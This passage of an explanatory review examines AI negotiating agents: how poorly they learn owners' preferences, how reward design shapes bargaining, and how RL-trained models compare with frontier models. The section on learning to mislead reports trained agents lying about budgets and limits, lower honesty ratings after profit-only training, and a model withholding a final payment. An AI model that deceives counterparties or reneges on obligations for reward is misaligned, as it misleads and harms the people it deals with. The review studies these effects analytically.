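It is also not far above guessing, since an agent that ranked the books at random would match its owner on half the pairs. The chat improved the ranking by about five pairs out of 45. An agent choosing between two typical books from the list would pick the one its owner liked less 39% of the time. The errors may be less serious than that rate suggests, because an agent is probably right more often when its owner strongly prefers one book.

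Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were in the market. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. Stronger negotiators would not have fixed that, because they could still bargain skilfully for a book their owner didn't want.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of relying on what participants asked for. Still, the result depends on which models and instructions it compared, since a small model and a flagship differ more than two politely worded prompts do. Both projects also tested only Anthropic's own models, on its own staff,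 so neither is independent evidence of how good those models are.

### Bargaining well for the wrong thing

The parts order shows how much a misunderstanding can cost. Suppose the buyer's agent swaps the values of the two extras, treating the long warranty as worth $12 and fast delivery as worth $4. It asks for the long warranty with 30-day delivery, settles at $108 and reports a gain of $14, but the true gain is $6.

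| Contract | Gain the agent reports | Buyer's true gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $108, 7 days, 12 months | – | $14 | $13 |
| $108, 30 days, 24 months | $14 | $6 | $9 |

To make up the lost $8 through haggling alone, the agent would have to get the long-warranty package for $100, only $1 above the seller's cost. Very few of the negotiating agents in this literature could do that reliably. The error would also be hard to spot afterwards, because the contract is within both sides' limits and their records match.

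Many of the tests described so far can't detect this problem because they give the agent correct valuations. A high score in TERMS-Bench or the business cases therefore measures how well an agent bargains when it already knows what its principal wants. Project Swap suggests that explaining those preferences to the agent is often harder than the bargaining.

An agent could get better information by asking its user questions when the answers matter, instead of trying to learn everything in advance. Few people could say exactly what fast delivery is worth to them, but if the seller offers it for an extra $8 a unit, the agent only has to ask whether it is worth more than that. The agents in Project Deal couldn't ask their users questions during negotiations, and Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate that way in practice. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard that suited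 his taste but was identical to the one he already owned, a purchase he would have avoided if the agent had been able to check with him first.

Firms may have an easier time than individuals, since they can often write down what they want. In 2021, Walmart's Canadian business used a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate with 89 suppliers over terms such as discounts and payment dates. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average. The chatbot predates ChatGPT, so these figures are weak evidence of how current language models would perform. Walmart used it for suppliers that its own buyers had no time to negotiate with, so the savings are relative to no negotiation, and a good human buyer might have saved more.

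## How much does training on negotiation improve agents?

A trainer can invent a buyer who knows exactly what fast delivery is worth, which a real buyer may not. A program draws limits for both sides at random, gives each agent only its own, and lets them bargain. Because the program has both limits, it can score the result exactly without human judgment.

Negotiation suits reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A model plays thousands of negotiations, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the moves that led to high scores.

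### A reward for the parts order

A simple reward for a buyer of the fast-delivery package is (122 − price) / 27 for a deal at or below the $122 limit, 0 for no deal, and −1 for a deal above the limit. A price of $108 scores 14/27, or about 0.52.

How failed negotiations are scored affects which offers are worth making or accepting. Suppose the buyer's agent has one bid left, and the seller has a 50% chance of accepting $100 and an 85% chance of accepting $110. In another negotiation, the seller's final price is $125, and the agent must accept it or walk away.

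| Score for no deal | Score for paying $125 | Better last bid | Take the $125 offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 (0.41 against 0.38) | Makes no difference |
| 0 | −1 | $100 (0.41 against 0.38) | No |
| −0.3 | −0.11, the actual loss | $110 (0.33 against 0.26) | Yes |
| −0.3 | −1 | $110 (0.33 against 0.26) | No |

A penalty for failing to agree makes the agent bid higher. If losses are also scored at their actual size, with no extra penalty, the agent does best to pay up to $130.10 rather than end without a deal, because a loss of $8.10 scores −0.3, the same as no deal.

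A harsh penalty for losses can also discourage the agent from accepting good offers. Suppose one in ten offers that the agent reads as $119 is really above its limit, and that accepting a true $119 offer earns 0.11. With a penalty of 1, accepting these offers earns about zero on average (0.9 × 0.11 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0), so the agent gains nothing over refusing them. With a penalty of 0.5, accepting earns about 0.05.

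Most of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same negotiation. Suppose an agent buys at $108, $115 and $125 in three attempts and walks away in a fourth, and the last two attempts both score 0. GRPO subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so it discourages overpaying and walking away equally.

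### What the best untrained bargainers do

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026) first tested which models already bargain well. Its agents make binding offers through commands separate from their messages, so an agent can write that it might agree to $100 without committing itself.

The seller names the first price, and the two sides negotiate for up to ten rounds. Each of the five models played both roles against every model, including itself, in 15,000 negotiations total. The table covers the 10,000 in which a deal was feasible, and the overall figures count failed negotiations as zero.

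| Model | Buyer's share per deal | Buyer's share overall | Seller's share per deal | Seller's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. But o3 also gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller, and had the highest agreement rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up only 43% per round and closed the fewest deals as a seller.

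Opening high and then conceding works because the seller doesn't know what the buyer can pay. In the parts order, a seller that opens at $105 can never get more than that, even from a buyer with a limit of $122. If it opens higher and keeps conceding, a buyer with a high limit may accept early, and one with a limit of $104 still gets an offer it can afford. Different buyers then pay different prices, which economists call price discrimination. o3 got 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when it sold to another copy of itself.

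This is a correlation across five models, so o3 may have done well for other reasons. Sellers also shouldn't copy the multiple, because costs in this test were low compared with listed prices. By the test's formulas, o3's opening price on a typical second-hand item was only about 14% above the posted price. A parts seller that tripled its $95 cost would ask for $285, and the buyer would probably leave.

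Conceding quickly didn't produce more deals for buyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining bargaining room per round, and as a buyer it had the smallest share and the lowest agreement rate, at 86.4%.

The researchers also sorted the results into five groups by the buyer's limit. As a buyer, o3 got 44% to 50% of the surplus in every group, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% in the group with the lowest limits and 30% in the group with the highest. Their explanation is that o3 scales its offers to the value of the item, while a weaker buyer needs a wide bargaining range to make up for its mistakes.

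### When imitation and reward pull apart

The same researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with a reward for valid commands, consistent offers and a large share of the surplus. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reward |
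|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share per deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's rate of loss-making sales in no-deal cases | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the models hold out for better terms, but the reward stage reversed this. On most measures, the fully trained models ended within 2 percentage points of where they started.

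Imitation helped only some models. It raised the 8B buyer's overall share from 12% to 28%, partly because the buyer closed more deals. The 14B seller got much more from each deal after imitation, but it closed so many fewer deals that its overall share fell from 38% to at most 34%. Imitation helped most on cheap items. In the cheapest group, it raised the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5%, but the reward stage undid this gain too.

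*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* attributes the return of loss-making sales and the smaller shares to the reward, which gave zero for surplus both when an agent walked away and when it accepted a loss. This is a good explanation for the loss-making sales but a poor one for the smaller shares, because other researchers also scored walking away as zero and trained agents that captured far more. The opponent, the size of the models or the amount of training may have affected the shares more.

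### A seller with three buyers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had much better results with Qwen3-30B in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. Their seller has one product and three possible buyers, each in a private conversation. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it can't haggle fully with everyone. One buyer can pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%. All three open at 25% to 30%, so the seller can't tell from the first bids who can pay more.

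The seller's reward is the share it captures of the gap between its cost and the list price, up to 1. Ending without a deal scores 0. An offer below cost or a badly formatted message scores −1 and ends the negotiation.

The seller learned in three stages over 72 training steps. In the first 12 steps, it stopped offering to sell below cost. By step 30, it was closing more deals, but at barely more than cost. After that, it learned to get high prices and find the buyer who could pay most.

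Liu and colleagues then tested it on 128 new products, with two negotiations for each. The surplus column covers completed deals only.

| Seller | Agreement rate | Surplus captured | Deals with the richest buyer | Below-cost errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 35.5% | 0.048 | 57.1% | 14.8% | −0.151 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.8% | 0.700 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.580 |
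| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 0.181 | 38.2% | 0% | 0.123 |
| Kimi K2.6, thinking | 63.8% | 0.128 | 48.4% | 0.4% | 0.077 |

For example, a stroller organiser cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained seller spoke to one buyer and accepted $19.00. The trained seller quoted the list price to all three buyers, noticed which one raised its bids, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. GPT-5.1 also contacted almost every buyer but usually sold to the wrong one.

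The comparison with larger models favours the trained seller, because it was trained against the same buyer model under the same rules. GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 had not been trained for this game, and their developers have since released stronger models.

### Do the gains carry over?

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained seller under less familiar conditions, with five buyers, random budgets, nine messages and free choice of opening bids. It still captured 0.770 of the available margin per deal, compared with 0.421 for GPT-5.1. But it reached agreement in only 70.7% of negotiations, slightly less than the untrained model's 73.7%, while GPT-5.1 did so in 95.1%. The trained seller's average reward was 0.540 against GPT-5.1's 0.400, a much smaller lead than before.

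Which seller is better depends on how much the firm loses when a sale fails. A firm that can sell the same part tomorrow might prefer the trained agent, but GPT-5.1 could be the better choice if an unsold part loses much of its value by then. The buyers were also only somewhat unfamiliar, since all were versions of the same model saved at different points in its training.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* provides a harder test of transfer. It trained that buyer model one-to-one against an ordinary Qwen3-30B seller, which raised the buyer's average reward from 0.013 to 0.766 and its agreement rate from 73.4% to 92.0%. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in training, the buyer's average reward was about half as high, at 0.408, and its agreement rate was 75.0%. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached agreement with the same seller more often,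 in 91.4% of negotiations, but its average reward was only 0.182, less than half the trained buyer's.

The trained buyer also outscored the GPT-5.4 buyer against sellers with hostile instructions, by 0.695 to 0.380 when the seller begged and by 0.499 to 0.126 when the seller insulted the buyer. Against a seller that refused almost everything, the trained buyer scored only 0.117, but no other model scored much above zero.

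Training produced smaller gains on contracts with many terms. Tabacof and Joglekar trained Gemma 4 sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. On a scale where 1 is the seller's best possible contract and a failed negotiation scores −0.3, training added between 0.001 and 0.089 in the main runs. With the best setting, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. Training accounts for most of that lead, but the model was already competitive without it, scoring 0.525.

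An average score can hide poor transfer to some opponents. Making each training step ten times larger raised the smallest model's average score by 0.050, but the model did far better against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. Terra comes from the same company as the buyers used in training, so the model may have learned habits that work mainly on GPT models. Firms should therefore test a trained agent against models from several companies.

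Tabacof and Joglekar kept car sales out of training. On those deals, only two of the eight gains from the main runs were clearly above zero. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

None of these experiments trained agents on contingency clauses. A trainer could score a clause in the parts order by its expected value, but would have to assume a probability of delay, and the agent would learn to rely on that assumption. The reward would also have to cover what happens after signing. An agent rewarded only for profit might learn to withhold the last payment, which GPT-5.6-Sol already did often in the catering test without such training.

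### A larger surplus or a larger share?

If a parts seller learns to get $112 instead of $108, its score rises, but the buyer loses $4. If it learns to offer fast delivery instead of the basic package, it creates $7 that both sides can share. A reward based only on the seller's gain encourages both kinds of improvement equally.

Tabacof and Joglekar measured the difference by splitting each seller's gain into two parts. One part came from terms on which the sides always want opposite things, such as price, and the other from terms that left room for trades. The table compares trained and untrained versions on negotiations that both completed.

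| Model and size of training step | Seller's gain, opposed terms | Seller's gain, other terms | Change for buyer | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, standard | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B, standard | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 4.5B, tripled | +0.037 | +0.051 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B, tripled | +0.062 | +0.015 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B, tripled | +0.065 | +0.015 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

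With the standard step size, buyers lost about nine tenths of what the two larger sellers gained, and the changes in total value were too small to distinguish from zero. With the step size tripled, buyers lost about half of what those sellers gained, so the rest of the gain was new value. It is unclear why the larger steps helped, and each version was trained only once, so another run might give a different split.

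The seller with three buyers created value in another way, by finding the buyer who wanted the product most. In the stroller example, the richest buyer would have paid up to $38.37 and the next richest $25.83. Selling to the richest created a surplus of $19.62 instead of $7.08, of which the seller kept $13.75 and the buyer gained $5.87. Some of the training gain in that study therefore benefits the market as a whole, although the deals the seller lost by holding out reduce that benefit.

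### Learning to mislead

Before training, the buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* quickly offered its full $56 budget. After training, it opened at $10 for the same product, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and falsely told the seller that it could go no higher. The seller accepted. The reward used in training did nothing to discourage the false claim.

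*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether training makes such claims more common. In each round of the game, both agents send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in one role at a time, using two algorithms, and rewarded it only for its own profit. GPT-5.2 saw both agents' limits and rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for an agent that helps the other side even at its own expense.

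Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty fell by about 0.35 points. Trained sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and their honesty fell by 0.44 or 0.72. In these cases, the trained agent knew the other side's limit, but the other side didn't know the trained agent's.

Part of the fall in honesty ratings may reflect tougher prices rather than more lies. In one example from a trained model, the seller's first message said only that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties", but the seller asked for $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. GPT-5.2 rated that seller's honesty 0. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also say the problem is more in the offers than in the language.

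Untrained models also mislead. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its limit was $1.32. Across the five untrained models in the study, agents that knew the other side's limit had average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3, yet they got less than half of the surplus. Training taught Qwen3-8B to profit from knowing the other side's limit.

Training one side could be very costly for the other. With one of the two algorithms, the trained seller's deals averaged slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer, an untrained Qwen3-8B, sometimes bid above that limit, so a check in code would have prevented those losses.

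The trained sellers also came to depend on knowing the buyer's limit. Without that information, they earned less than the untrained model in all four comparisons, apparently because they asked for too much and lost deals. The paper's profit figures don't quite match its agreement rates, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

### When both sides train

A trained agent may lose its advantage once its opponents train too. The buyer model from the one-to-one study captured 84% of the surplus in its deals with an untrained seller. Liu and colleagues then trained their seller against that buyer, and the seller captured 70% of the margin up to the list price. The side that trained last did very well both times, although the two percentages measure different things and the seller had three buyers to choose from.

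Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained both sides at once by having one model play buyer and seller against itself. Prices shifted towards the seller in most conditions rather than settling on an even split, and the agents reached fewer deals than before training. In one condition, the two sides' combined gain fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. The experiment used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so two stronger models might reach better outcomes.

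The lost deals were avoidable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some good deals must fail when the ranges of the buyer's and seller's possible limits overlap, but in this case the ranges never overlapped. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was always at most $2.10 and the buyer's at least $2.10, so a price of $2.10 would always have worked. The prompts gave both agents enough information to work that out, but each had learned to hold out for a better price.
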